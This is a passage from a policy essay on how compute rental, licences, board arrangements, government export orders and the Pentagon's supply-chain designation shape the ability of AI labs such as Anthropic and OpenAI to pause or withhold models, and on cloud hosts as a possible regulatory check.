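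No one has reported that Microsoft threatened to switch off the machines OpenAI rented, and Nadella tried to reassure customers that the service would continue. If OpenAI had owned all its data centers, the employees could still have left, and Microsoft could still have used its license and its own machines to put them to work, so the board would probably have lost anyway. If Microsoft had not had the license, the employees would have had to train a new model from scratch, and the board could have waited longer for them to change their minds. The license therefore seems to have mattered more than OpenAI's reliance on rented machines. But the license was useful to Microsoft only because it also had spare computing power, which was scarce in 2023.

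Microsoft also helped choose OpenAI's board, though it was a supplier without a vote. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others, according to California Insider. Amazon and Google might have similar influence over Anthropic despite holding non-voting shares, but their position would be weaker because Anthropic has several hosts and has not announced a license like Microsoft's. A conflict at Anthropic is more likely between the trust's directors and the company's founders and employees. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule the trust, they could settle such a conflict by voting, without threatening to resign.

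### Can a lab with fixed bills afford to wait?

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a passage quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if stronger models arrive before the necessary safeguards. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion and owes suppliers far more than it did then.

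Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough to proceed, according to Sharma. The board and the trust must both approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against its mission and the interests of people its work affects. Its directors may therefore accept losses for the sake of safety, but the law does not specify when they must.

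Sharma suggests that a company calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. Anthropic's minimum payments in the year after September 2026 come to about $70.7 billion, or $17.4 billion for 90 days. Mowshowitz puts its cash and similar reserves at $131 billion before the public share sale. Even if Anthropic earned nothing for those 90 days, it could cover the minimum payments with about 13% of that money.

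The larger cost is lost growth. The table is based on the assumption that the delay keeps revenue at its third-quarter level for one quarter, after which revenue grows at the old rate.

| Growth per quarter without a delay | Revenue over 12 months without a delay | Revenue with one quarter of no growth | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $86.6 billion | $78.7 billion | $8 billion |
| 27% | $127.7 billion | $100.5 billion | $27 billion |
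| 47% | $194.6 billion | $132.3 billion | $62 billion |

These loss estimates are probably too high, because customers would keep using older models and some would buy more of them. The estimates also assume that the lab never catches up on the growth it missed. A lab that owned its data centers would lose the same revenue. The temptation to release a model early therefore comes mostly from competition, and renting adds to it when the lab has too little cash to cover its bills.

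That could happen in a long pause, when Anthropic's revenue might no longer cover its minimum payments and Google could postpone part of the money it has promised. Google's promise probably matters less than it did in the spring, because Google has since bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering and should have at most $10 billion left to invest. A lab that owned its machines could wait longer only if it had not borrowed to buy them.

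Fixed payments discourage a lab from withholding a finished model more than from delaying its training. If the lab pauses training while customers are waiting for compute, it can use the idle machines to serve them and may earn more for a while. If it withholds a finished model, it has already spent the money on training and gets nothing for it.

Anthropic has held back a finished model at least once. In April 2026 it decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding software flaws, and gave access to a limited group that included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. So large compute commitments don't always force a release. But compute was scarce that spring, and a large model is expensive to offer to everyone, so holding it back cost Anthropic less than it would have if the company had had spare capacity.

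In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its models can speed up its own research.

### When a government gives the order

In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, although it owned no part of them. The Commerce Department used export controls to do this on June 12, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). Export controls restrict what companies may send or make available to foreigners, and can cover software and technology as well as physical goods.

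Owning its data centers would not have helped Anthropic, because the order applied to the company that made the models. Google would have had to obey the same order for Gemini, and an American lab that moved to a foreign host would still be subject to American export law. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose by almost half in the quarter that began on July 1, so the 19-day stop did little lasting harm, at least while demand was growing.

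Lawfare's article also describes an executive order from the same month that called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the article calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government therefore has partial control over model releases in the United States, though no law formally gives it that power.

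Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who may decide how a customer uses a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems.

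Courts have disagreed about the designation. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). A month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November.

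The Pentagon was in much the same position as a lab that rents its data centers. It relied on something a company controlled, and it feared that the company would use that control in a crisis. It could have reduced the risk with a license and its own copy of the weights, as Microsoft has for OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's cloud providers could have made the designation much more damaging. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so applying this literally would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. Anthropic replied that the law gave Hegseth no such power. The three companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers for non-defense work.

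Owning its data centers would have protected Anthropic here, because no landlord with Pentagon contracts could have evicted it. But Anthropic would still have needed chips, repairs and electricity from companies that might also sell to the military, and it would have lost its sales through the cloud marketplaces. Leasing from investment funds and developers with no defense business would offer similar protection for the machines without the cost of buying them.

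### Hosts as a check on labs

Outside control may endanger a lab, but it could be useful to everyone else. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that companies that rent out compute should help governments regulate AI. They could protect the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and enforce the rules by cutting off access.

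A host can do much of this using the same signs that might reveal a lab's plans to a competitor. It can tell training from other work, for example, because the load from a finished model rises and falls with demand. If a host sees 100,000 chips working on one job for 90 days, and each chip does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, the job uses about 3 × 10^26 calculations in total. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26, so the host could tell that the job had crossed the threshold without seeing any part of the model. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

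This kind of oversight has gaps. If a lab spreads its work over several hosts, each host sees only part of it, so a regulator would have to combine their records. Counting the computing that went into a model also doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous. Outside evaluators working inside the lab can test the model itself, though they depend on the lab's cooperation. A host's records could help them check that the lab had told them about every large training run.

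When a lab leases a data center directly, there may be no cloud company monitoring its work. A law could give the same duties to the site's operator or to the lab, but having the lab report on itself is a weaker check.

Hosts also have poor incentives to act alone. Amazon and Oracle would lose too much by cutting off Anthropic or OpenAI. Google could gain from stopping Claude, so its rivals could reasonably suspect its motives if it did so on safety grounds.

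In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network, saying that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline for about a month, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The case shows that a host can enforce rules quickly, and that a private company can decide on its own whether another company stays online. If a regulator gave the order instead, with a right of appeal, enforcement would still be quick and there would be less risk of a host using safety as an excuse to harm a competitor.

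A lab that owns all its infrastructure answers to fewer outsiders. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each belong to a company whose founders hold most of the votes, and none needs another cloud company's permission to train or run a model. If a founder wanted to release a model that the safety staff thought was dangerous, no outside host or licensee could block the release. Employees could still resign together, as OpenAI's threatened to do, and the government could order the company to withdraw the model, as it ordered Anthropic to do.
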